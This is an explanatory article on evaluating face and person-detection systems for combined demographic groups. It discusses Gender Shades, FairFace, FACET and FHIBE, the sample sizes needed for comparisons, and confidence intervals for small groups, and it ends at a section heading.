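# Intersectional Evaluation of Vision Systems: Measuring Performance for Combined Social Groups from Small Samples

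## What is an intersectional evaluation of a vision system?

A vision system is software that analyzes images, for example to detect pedestrians in a street scene or to check whether two photographs show the same person. Developers usually summarize its performance in a single figure, often the share of test images it gets right. A disaggregated evaluation reports that figure separately for each group of people. An intersectional evaluation is a disaggregated evaluation whose groups combine at least two attributes, such as gender and skin tone. Darker-skinned women then have their own result, instead of being counted only in the results for women and for darker-skinned people. Each such combination is an intersectional group, which researchers often call a "cell" because it occupies one cell of a table with one attribute along each side.

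Accuracy should be measured separately for each group because an overall average mostly reflects the majority and can hide failures on smaller groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. A test set has 90 images from group A and ten from group B, and the system gets every image of A right and every image of B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Other fields have rules to prevent averages from hiding such differences. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

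### From photographs to a gap

The evaluator first chooses a task and a performance measure. Much of the work in this area concerns faces, where the tasks differ. A gender classifier labels one photograph "female" or "male", and its output is checked against the label on file. A face recognition system compares two photographs. It can fail by matching two different people (a false match) or by missing that both pictures show the same person (a false non-match). Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, complain that newspapers made broad claims about face recognition based on results from gender classifiers. The evaluator must also decide what to do with faces that the system never detects. Leaving them out makes the system's performance look better than it is, and if detection fails more often for one group, it also hides part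 of the gap between groups.

Next, everyone in the test set needs a label for each attribute. Barocas and colleagues distinguish social categories such as race and gender from observable properties such as skin tone or glasses. Race and gender matter most for questions of justice, but nobody can reliably determine them from a photograph. Skin tone is easier to judge by eye but is weaker evidence of who belongs to a disadvantaged group. The labels also limit what an evaluation can find. A test set labeled only "female" and "male" cannot reveal the failures that Scheuerman and colleagues found in a 2019 test. According to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), the commercial face analysis services they tested did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary genders at all.

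Once the labels are in place, the evaluator crosses the attributes so that each combination forms a cell, counts the errors in each cell, divides by the number of people in that cell, and compares the resulting error rates. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates, or between one group's rate and a stated reference such as the overall rate.

Here is an invented gender classifier, with 1,000 test faces, one per person. Each cell gives the number of people the classifier gets wrong.

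| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Lighter skin | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 75 of 650 (11.5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both skin tones | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The classifier gets almost a third of darker-skinned women wrong, but its error rate is 10% for women and for men, and 10% for darker-skinned and for lighter-skinned people. Darker-skinned women have 15 errors, ten more than the overall rate predicts. These extra errors don't show in the totals because lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men each have ten fewer errors than predicted. For the totals to balance, lighter-skinned men must also have ten extra errors, but there are so many of them that their error rate hardly changes. If all four groups were the same size, equal rates by gender and by skin tone would mean that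 lighter-skinned men had the same error rate as darker-skinned women. A serious failure in a single group is therefore easiest to miss when that group is a small part of the test set, as darker-skinned women have often been in face datasets.

### A legal argument and its mathematical form

The idea comes from American employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined how courts treated discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later layoff based on seniority. The court considered sex and race separately and refused to let the plaintiffs combine the two claims. It found no sex discrimination because the company had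 hired white women before 1964, and it recommended consolidating the race claim with a separate race case. Crenshaw argued that such a "single-axis framework" defines sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men, so it protects Black women only where their experience coincides with that of one of these groups. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, another of the cases, the court limited the plaintiff to statistics on Black women. The firm employed so few that promoting two of them to supervisor would have produced the expected share. Crenshaw observed that with such a small sample, the plaintiff could not have shown discrimination under the legal theory the case relied on, even after proving that qualified Black women were available.

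A formal version of the argument appeared in machine learning nearly thirty years later. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) borrowed a term from the rigging of electoral districts to describe a classifier that appears fair on each of a few pre-defined groups but badly violates fairness on combinations of them. In their example, a population is split evenly by race and, independently, by gender, and a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, but no Black women.

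To rule this out, Kearns and colleagues set a condition on every group *g* in a large collection. Let α(*g*) be the group's share of the population, and β(*g*) the absolute difference between the rate of positive decisions in the group and the rate overall. The classifier passes at level γ if

α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ for every group *g*.

In the example, Black women make up a quarter of the population and their rate of positive decisions is 0, compared with 0.5 overall, so the product of their share and the gap is 0.125. A parallel definition uses false positives instead of positive decisions. The groups have to be defined from the attributes in advance. Otherwise one could call any imperfect classifier unfair to the group of exactly the people it got wrong.

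The formula multiplies each gap by group size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate well, but this gives large gaps in small groups little weight. In the invented table, darker women are 5% of the sample and their error rate is 20 percentage points from the overall rate, which gives 0.01. Lighter men are 65% of the sample with a gap of about 1.5 points, which also gives about 0.01. The formula therefore treats the two gaps as equal violations, even though the gap for darker women is about 13 times as large. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues build on this definition in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026). They concede that neglecting small groups is a real inadequacy of the technical approach, but argue that evaluating every group with enough data still has merit.

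Finding violations can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that when there are too many groups to list, the search is as hard as a learning problem with no efficient general solution, although ordinary heuristics worked on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. They found violations like those in the toy example when they applied standard methods to real data, so such violations can arise without anyone intending them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common techniques for making classifiers fair often met their targets for each attribute separately but left substantial violations in the combined groups.

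### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of gender classifiers, made intersectional evaluation famous in computer vision. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, found that existing test sets had too few of the people they wanted to study. IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

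So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). All six countries ranked well for the share of women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Parliamentarians were also a practical choice because they are public figures whose portraits are posted on government websites under permissive licences. The portraits show them facing the camera in reasonable light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on less orderly pictures.

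Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", partly to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one step. They judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru called binary gender labels reductionist but used them because the products they tested offered no other gender categories.

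In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three had published its classifier's accuracy on existing benchmarks. The error rates below are the study's, and the headcounts are calculated from the percentage shares it gives for each group.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
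|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 271 | 318 | 296 | 385 | 1,270 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were adequate. Unlike the invented classifier above, these systems already looked bad one attribute at a time: IBM's got 20.3% of women wrong against 5.6% of men, and 22.4% of darker faces against 3.2% of lighter ones. The four-way split showed that darker women, who were 21.3% of the sample, accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the product. It also showed that Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so skin tone alone does not explain its errors. The table alone is not enough to tell whether darker women fared worse than the two separate disadvantages would predict.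 Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained the result, but the pattern persisted in the South African portraits alone.

The "error rate" in the published table is the share of each group that the system misclassified, so the group sizes in the table are the right denominators for anyone reusing it. The paper instead defines "error rate" as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of mistakes among the faces a system classified as female. The figures do not fit that definition. IBM's system misclassified 34.7% of 271 darker women, or 94 people, and 7.1% of 296 lighter women, or 21. Together they make 115 of 567 women, or 20.3%, which is exactly the study's rate for women overall. Rates combine this way when each is divided by the size of its group. The paper also appears to have swapped the labels for positive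 predictive value and true positive rate. IBM's system classified 452 women correctly and 39 men as female, so its positive predictive value for women is 452 out of 491, or 92.1%, but the paper reports 92.1% as the true positive rate.

Microsoft's figures pass the same check to within about a tenth of a point, but those for Face++ don't quite pass. Its printed group rates imply a rate of 19.6% for all women, while the paper reports 21.3%. Changing the rate for lighter women from the printed 6.0% to about 9.5% would remove most of the mismatch, so the 6.0% may be a misprint. This would not affect the figure for darker women.

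### How much of a gap could be luck?

A test set stands in for a larger population, and a different draw of people would have produced somewhat different rates. The difference between the rate in the sample and the rate in the population, due to who happened to be in the sample, is the sampling error. Nobody can observe it in a particular case, since that would require knowing the population rate. Its typical size, the standard error, is easy to estimate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent people it is

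√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

Suppose a classifier gets ten people wrong in a sample of 100. The standard error of the estimated error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. Halving that to one and a half points would take four times as many people, 400, at the same error rate.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 4% to 16%. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if evaluators drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population rate. The method is an approximation, and it is less accurate when the sample contains few errors.

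Now suppose the same classifier gets 16 people wrong in a second group of 100, a gap of six points. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two population rates were equal. The standard test gives about 0.21, so chance would produce such a gap in roughly one comparison out of five. Few researchers would call the gap established, because the customary threshold is 0.05. The groups may still differ, however. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about minus 3 to plus 15 points, and a 15-point difference would matter a great deal. The p-value is also not the probability that the gap is due to luck, which would depend on how plausible a real difference was to begin with.

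Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in the IBM result. For darker women, 94 errors among 271 people give a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from about 29% to 40%. For lighter men, with one error among 385 people, the simple formula gives a lower limit below zero, but an interval calculated directly from the binomial distribution runs from about 0.01% to 1.4%. The lower limit for the women is more than 27 points above the upper limit for the men. The gap of 34.4 points is about twelve times its standard error, and its p-value is far smaller than one in a billion.

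That rules out only sampling error. Members of parliament in official portraits are not a random sample of the people who encounter these products, and Barocas and colleagues point out that the study did not account for age, facial expression, hairstyle, glasses or image resolution. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, meaning they are good at finding disparities but lack the controls needed for conclusive evidence about them.

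### The figures after 2017

All three companies released new versions of their software within seven months of the original audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reran the benchmark in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, far more than for any other group. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups shrank from 34.4 to 16.7 points at IBM, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 20.8 to 1.5 at Microsoft. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had cut error rates for darker-skinned men and women by up to 20 times, and attributed the problem to training data with too little variety in skin tone, hairstyle, jewellery and eyewear.

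The benchmark was large enough to show a 20-point gap clearly, but it was barely large enough to show whether any gap remained after Microsoft's system improved. The remaining 1.5 points amount to about four misclassified darker women and no misclassified lighter men. An exact test gives a p-value near 0.03, below the customary threshold of 0.05, but one fewer error would have raised it to about 0.07.

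Companies outside the original study had not improved in the same way. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon, which misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and 8.7% of people overall, and the smaller firm Kairos, which misclassified 22.5% and 6.6%. A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), found a similar pattern. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, and the gaps by gender and by skin tone were notably larger for Clarifai, the only one whose gender classifier no earlier audit had publicly examined. Companies may be fixing the problems that outsiders measure. Outside pressure had other effects too. According to Barocas and colleagues, one of the three original companies later stopped developing face-based AI, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

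A well-known benchmark may also stop being a fair test. When Qiu and colleagues ran the parliamentary portraits through the Microsoft and Amazon services again, the error rates for darker women were 4.1% and 3.3%, respectively. Microsoft's highest error rate was now for darker men, at 6.6%. Qiu and colleagues warned that the companies might by then have used the portraits, directly or in effect, as training material. Their own classifier, which had not been trained on the portraits, misclassified 19.6% of darker women and 0.3% of lighter men, a pattern close to the original one. Which group fares worst can also depend on the product and on the attributes the evaluator combines. *My Kind of Woman* (2024), which sorted faces by race, gender and perceived attractiveness, found that Black subjects were less disadvantaged with Amazon's service, while the service's accuracy fell more for Asian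 women in the "unattractive" category.

Qiu and colleagues ran a larger test on MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs labeled by race instead of skin type. MORPH has 24,857 images of African-American women, while the parliamentary set has 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service misclassified 930 of MORPH's images of African-American women, or 3.7%, and 73 of its 35,276 images of white men, or 0.2%. Amazon's error rates for the same groups were 7.1% and 0.5%. Both services and the researchers' own classifier had their highest error rates on African-American women.

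## How quickly do combined groups run out of data?

Gender Shades crossed two attributes with two categories each, making four cells. The number of cells is the product of the category counts, so every new attribute multiplies it. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) published 108,501 face photographs with labels for seven race groups, nine age bands and two genders. Crossing these three attributes gives 7 × 9 × 2 = 126 cells, and adding a six-point skin tone scale would make 756.

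Combining groups divides the same photographs among more cells, one for each combination of age, race and gender. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, count 10,954 images in FairFace's test portion, an average of 87 per cell. Only 439 of these images show people aged 60 or over, an average of about 16 for each of the 28 cells in that age range (two age bands, seven race groups, two genders). At an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points with 87 images and 7.5 points with 16.

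Combined groups shrink fastest when they join several uncommon categories, because the shares multiply. Middle Eastern people make up 11% of the test images, women 47%, and people aged 60 or over 4%. If the three attributes were unrelated, older Middle Eastern women would account for 0.2% of the images, or about 23.

This happens even though Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced FairFace by race. They labelled 7,125 random faces from a Flickr collection, estimated the racial mix of each country's pictures, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. They did not try to balance every combination of attributes, which they consider possible only in a laboratory. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, add that models often perform less consistently on small groups, so the estimates are least accurate for the people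 the model is most likely to fail.

### Why the usable count is smaller still

Many performance measures use only part of a cell. A false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, and a miss rate is the share of actual positives that it fails to flag. Suppose a system checks chest scans for a disease, and a cell contains 87 patients. If 10% of them have the disease, the miss rate is calculated from about nine people, and each missed case raises it by about 11 percentage points. If the disease affects only 1% of such patients, there is a 42% chance that the cell contains no one with the disease, which would leave the miss rate undefined.

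Combining just three attributes can reduce a dataset of thousands to a handful of people per group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The data are hospital records rather than images, but group sizes shrink in the same way. The set includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups by gender, age and race or ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Some measures have even less data to draw on. For example, the share of readmitted patients whom a risk score fails to flag is calculated only from patients who returned to hospital within 30 days.

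Some object detection errors can't be assigned to a social group. If a detector labels a lamp post as a person, there is no real person whose skin tone or age could be recorded. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares groups by recall, the share of real people that a model finds or classifies correctly, and leaves out false positives. This choice is reasonable, but it means that the comparisons cover only one kind of error.

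### What current test sets contain

FACET is Meta's benchmark for detecting, outlining and classifying people. Its annotators marked each person's perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone, along with one of 52 roles such as nurse or guitarist. Sony AI's benchmark, FHIBE, covers a wider range of tasks, and the people in its images described themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) gives cell counts for both. The FairFace averages below are calculated from its published totals.

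| | FHIBE | FACET | FairFace, test portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,318 images of 1,981 people | about 32,000 images of 50,000 people | 10,954 images |
| Attributes crossed | age, pronouns, ancestry subregion, skin tone | age, gender presentation, skin tone | age, gender, race |
| Who supplied the labels | the people pictured | trained annotators | online crowd workers |
| Possible cells | 3,600 | 90 | 126 |
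| Cells with any images | 1,234 | 82 | not published |
| Typical cell | 9 images (median) | 284 images (median) | 87 images (average) |
| Smallest cell | 1 image | 1 image | about 16 on average at ages 60 and over |

Two-thirds of FHIBE's possible combinations are empty, while the largest has 1,129 images, more than a tenth of the dataset. The median non-empty combination has nine images, but this overstates the evidence because each person could submit up to ten photographs, so all nine could show the same person. Some images also count towards several combinations, because people could report more than one ancestry.

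FACET's cells overlap much more. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone from a photograph on the ten-point Monk scale, and each could choose several neighbouring tones. The shares of people in the ten tones add up to about 270%, so the same person often appears in two or three cells. Errors in these judgements are a separate problem that larger samples do not solve.

FACET's annotators perceived only 95 of the 50,000 people as outside the gender binary, and not all 95 were usable in every test. For Mask R-CNN, a model that outlines people in images, Gustafson and colleagues report that 74% of this group's outlines closely matched the true ones, compared with 84.6% for people with more stereotypically male attributes. The group's recall figures at fixed thresholds are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that it had 50 people in this test. If so, the standard error is about six points,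 and the 10.6-point gap is 1.7 standard errors. That is too small to rule out chance by the usual standard, but the sample is also too small to rule out a serious failure.

### What Xiang and colleagues found with FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, including face detection, face verification and pose estimation. To find the groups with the best and worst results, they kept only groups with at least ten people. They compared these in pairs with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the scores from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They counted a pair only if its p-value was below 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, a strict correction for making many comparisons.

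People who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry appeared more often in the best-performing groups, and people who were 50 or over, had darker skin or had African ancestry appeared more often in the worst-performing ones. Individual models departed from this pattern. RetinaFace, a face detector, did best on people of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin type who use "she", and worst on people of African ancestry with the second-lightest type who use "he". MTCNN, another face detector, did best on people of African ancestry with the second-lightest type who use "she", and worst on people of European ancestry with a medium type who use "he".

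Xiang and colleagues measured a disparity as one minus the ratio of the worse group's median score to the better group's. They used the test only to decide which pairs to keep, and its p-value doesn't give a range for the disparity in the population. In a separate analysis of the causes of errors, they estimated standard errors by resampling the data 5,000 times.

Combining a minimum group size of ten people with a strict significance threshold can also make real differences impossible to detect. Suppose two groups have ten people each, with one score per person. The smallest p-value the test can give is about 0.00001, reached when everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other. With 97 groups there are 4,656 pairs, and the corrected threshold falls just below that value, so no two groups of ten could pass. Having several images per person loosens this limit, but only by treating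 images of the same person as separate evidence. A group's absence from the list of significant disparities is therefore weak evidence that the models work well for it.

### How many people does a comparison need?

An evaluator can work out the necessary sample size before collecting any images. One formula applies when the aim is to measure a single group's rate with a certain precision. If the expected rate is *p* and the 95% interval should extend a distance *w* on either side of the estimate, the number of people is

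*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*².

This is the standard error formula rearranged. For an expected error rate of 10%, it gives about 384 people for an interval of plus or minus three points and about 3,460 for plus or minus one point.

The other formula applies when the aim is to detect a difference between two groups. It needs the two error rates the evaluator wants to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a value for power, the probability that the test will find the difference if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people in each group is

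*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

An observed gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that wide, the observed gap would fall short about half the time because of sampling error. If the true gap were 0.84 standard errors wider, the chance of a significant result would rise to 80%.

Suppose the evaluator wants to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. The terms in square brackets are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which add up to 0.1375, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0025. So *n* is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 independent people in each group. Telling 5% from 7.5% would take almost 1,470 in each group.

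Few of the cells in the table above have close to 430 people. Filling all 126 of FairFace's cells to that level would take about 54,000 people, five times the number of images in its test portion. If one group's error rate were 5%, the other's would have to be about 18% for a comparison of two average cells, with 87 people each, to have 80% power. With 16 people each, the second rate would have to be over 40%, though the formula is only a rough guide at that size. For a miss rate, all 430 people must be actual positives. If one person in ten is an actual positive, each group needs 4,300 people.

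Using a very large comparison group reduces the number of people needed from the small group, but only up to a point. Even with unlimited data on the group with the 5% error rate, the formula requires about 280 people in the group with the 10% rate, because more data on the first group does not reduce the second group's sampling error.

Both formulas require a guess at the error rates, usually from a pilot study or an earlier version of the system. They also assume that each person counts once and that the evaluator plans a single comparison. Testing many pairs with a stricter threshold takes more people per group, which is one reason to choose a few groups in advance. Barocas and colleagues argue that conclusive evaluations are most feasible for a small number of especially salient groups, in settings where few other factors affect performance.

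### Recruiting for the small groups

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find members of a rare group. If the group makes up 1% of the population, an evaluator would have to sample about 43,000 people to find 430. In stratified recruitment, the evaluator instead sets a target for each group and recruits people until the target is met. Rare groups are then overrepresented, so a simple average over the sample gives them too much weight. To estimate overall performance, the evaluator has to multiply each group's rate by its share of the population and add up the results.

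FHIBE shows how hard the targets are to meet. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony wanted a roughly even spread over 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Its data vendors recruited people through online crowdsourcing, and Sony randomly discarded some images from groups that had more than necessary. Younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry were still over-represented, and older people under-represented. A perfectly even spread would still have given each group only about 40 people, less than a tenth of what the worked example requires.

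The vendors paid more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people. Xiang and colleagues think this may have encouraged some participants to submit other people's photographs. They removed 3,848 suspicious images of 1,718 people, which were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The checks therefore removed images from groups that already had too few. In a random sample of 400 of the remaining people, the team found 14 more whose pictures were online and removed them too.

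The project bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and kept 10,318 of them. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The images alone cost about $156 for each person in the final dataset. At that price, recruiting 430 people for each of the 50 groups would cost more than $3 million. Buying only one photograph per person would be cheaper, but the last people recruited for the rarest groups would probably cost more than average.

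### Dropping, minimum sizes and merging

Most evaluators work with the data they have. According to Herlihy and colleagues, evaluators usually exclude groups that are too small or merge them into a category such as "other".

A group can be excluded before anyone tests a model. When Kärkkäinen and Joo built the FairFace dataset, they began with categories for Native Americans and for Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, but discarded both because they found very few examples. Evaluations on FairFace therefore cover seven race groups, and nothing in the results indicates that two others are missing.

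Setting a minimum group size at least leaves a visible gap in the results. In their classification tests, Gustafson and colleagues compare two groups within a role only if both have at least 50 examples, and print a dash for smaller groups. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognized 60.6% of younger ballplayers and 75.5% of middle-aged ones, and the entry for older ballplayers is a dash. Readers can easily take the dash to mean that there is no problem, when it means that there were too few examples to tell.

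The same minimum does not seem to apply to all of FACET's results. For OFA, a model that locates whatever a text description names, recall was 26.7% for younger firefighters, 32.9% for middle-aged ones and 60% for older ones. Under a stricter standard for box position, recall for older firefighters was 20%. These two percentages for older firefighters fit a group of five or ten people, although they could also come from a larger multiple of five. With five people, the standard error of the 60% figure would be about 22 percentage points, so older firefighters' apparent advantage could easily be due to chance.

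No minimum size guarantees a useful estimate. A system with a true error rate of 10% has a 35% chance of making no errors on ten people, the minimum that Xiang and colleagues used. With 50 people, that chance is about half a percent, but the standard error is still more than four percentage points. Raising the minimum makes the published figures more reliable but excludes more groups. In the diabetes records, a minimum of ten would exclude a quarter of the groups, and a minimum of 25 would exclude almost half.

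Merging keeps everyone in the analysis, but the result is an average over the merged groups. Suppose three groups of 20 people have no errors, one error and eight errors. Their error rates are 0%, 5% and 40%, but the merged category has a rate of 15%, which isn't accurate for any of the three. An "other" category is especially prone to this problem, since the groups in it may have only their small size in common.

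Merging neighbouring categories on a scale is easier to defend. AlDahoul and colleagues combined FairFace's nine age bands into five, chosen to reflect different social and economic roles. The category for ages 20 to 39 then had 5,630 people, but the one for ages 60 and over still had only 439. Merging also hid any difference between people in their sixties and people over 70. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off in FACET, where adding labels represents people better but weakens the statistics.

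FACET also merged skin tones to examine hair type. For people with dreadlocks, it compared the three lightest tones with the three darkest and left out the four in between. At the stricter standard for box position, a person detector found 94.8% of the lighter group and 85.7% of the darker one. The dataset has only 296 people with dreadlocks. Even if all 296 were split evenly between these two groups, the 95% interval for the nine-point gap would run from about 2 to 16 points. Without merging, the same people would have been spread over ten skin tones.

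An evaluator who chooses the categories or the minimum size after seeing the results can also make a gap appear or disappear, so it is safer to fix both beforehand. Other methods keep small groups separate. Herlihy and colleagues use data from related groups to improve the estimates, and van Breugel and colleagues generate synthetic test cases, but both methods depend on assumptions about the people who are missing from the data.

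## How precisely can one small group's error rate be known?

An evaluator who keeps a small group in the results should report a confidence interval with its error rate. The usual choice, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It works worst when a group is small and errors are rare, a common combination in intersectional evaluations of accurate systems.

The weakness comes from how the standard error works. Score each person 1 if the system gets them wrong and 0 if it gets them right, and let *p* be the error rate in the population, which is also the average score. A score is 1 − *p* above the average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. The variance of a score, meaning its average squared distance from the average, is therefore

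*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

If the outcomes for different people are independent, their variances add, so the number of errors among *n* people has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The error rate is that number divided by *n*, so its variance is smaller by a factor of *n*², or *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

Since nobody knows *p*, the Wald interval uses the observed rate *p̂* instead:

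*p̂* ± 1.96 × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* ).

If the system makes no errors on the sample, *p̂* and the estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whatever the sample size. If the true error rate is 5%, a quarter of 27-person samples will contain no errors. The interval misses the true rate in all of them, so its coverage cannot be higher than 75%.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that larger samples do not reliably solve the problem. When the true error rate is 0.5%, the 95% Wald interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 people but only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of samples contain exactly one error, and the interval for such a sample just reaches 0.5% with 591 people but falls just short with 592. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected number of errors is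 at least five, but even then it can contain the true rate in only about 87% of samples.

### Better intervals for small samples

The Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, contains every population rate *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from each candidate *p* instead of from the observed rate, so it doesn't vanish when there are no errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for *x* errors among *n* people, with *z* = 1.96, gives the limits

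(*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z*√*n* / (*n* + *z*²) × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*) ).

With no errors, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 27 people, the upper limit is 3.84/30.84, or 12.5%. The center of the interval is almost the same as the error rate after adding two errors and two correct answers to the data. Applying the Wald formula to this enlarged data set gives the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which Brown and colleagues recommend for samples of more than 40.

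The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the population rate at which the chance of seeing *x* or fewer errors is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing *x* or more is 2.5%. Its coverage is never below 95% but is often well above it, so the intervals are wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is essential. An evaluator who has to certify that a group's error rate is below some threshold may want that guarantee.

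The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a standard prior distribution for the error rate, updates it with the data, and cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end. The updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½, as if the sample had an extra half an error and half a correct answer. The interval's average coverage is very close to 95%, but its upper limit is too low when the sample contains no errors. For 27 people that limit is 8.8%. If the true rate were 9%, about 8% of samples would contain no errors, and the interval would miss the true rate in all of them. Brown and colleagues correct this by using the Clopper–Pearson limit, 12.8%, when there are no errors.

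The Wilson interval has a similar weakness at very low error rates. Its coverage can fall to about 84% because its lower limit is too high after a single error. For one error among 27 people, the correction by Brown and colleagues reduces the lower limit from 0.66% to 0.19%. They recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 people.

### The South African portraits in Gender Shades

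Buolamwini and Gebru also published separate results for the 437 South African portraits in Gender Shades. The percentages imply 154 darker women, 192 darker men, 27 lighter women and 64 lighter men. Microsoft's gender classifier had an error rate of 23.8% for darker women and 0.0% for each of the other three groups.

The 23.8% error rate fits 36 errors among 151 women, but no whole number of errors among 154. The paper's other figures for Microsoft also imply 36 errors, so the service probably returned no result for three of the 154 women. The table gives 95% intervals for both groups of women.

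| Method | Lighter women: 0 errors among 27 | Darker women: 36 errors among 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 17.0% to 30.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 12.5% | 17.7% to 31.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 12.8% | 17.3% to 31.4% |
| Jeffreys, uncorrected | 0% to 8.8% | 17.6% to 31.1% |

The choice of method hardly matters for darker women but matters a lot for lighter women. Every interval for darker women starts at 17% or higher, so their error rate is clearly high even though the estimate is uncertain by about seven points in each direction. A system with a 10% error rate on lighter women would still have a 5.8% chance of making no errors on 27 of them, so this sample can't rule out a true rate above 10%.

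The three error rates of 0.0% also differ greatly in precision. The upper Wilson limit is 2.0% for darker men, 5.7% for lighter men and 12.5% for lighter women. The evidence of a low error rate is much stronger for darker men than for lighter women, so the identical rates don't show that the classifier works equally well for all three groups.

### Why overlapping intervals do not mean equal rates

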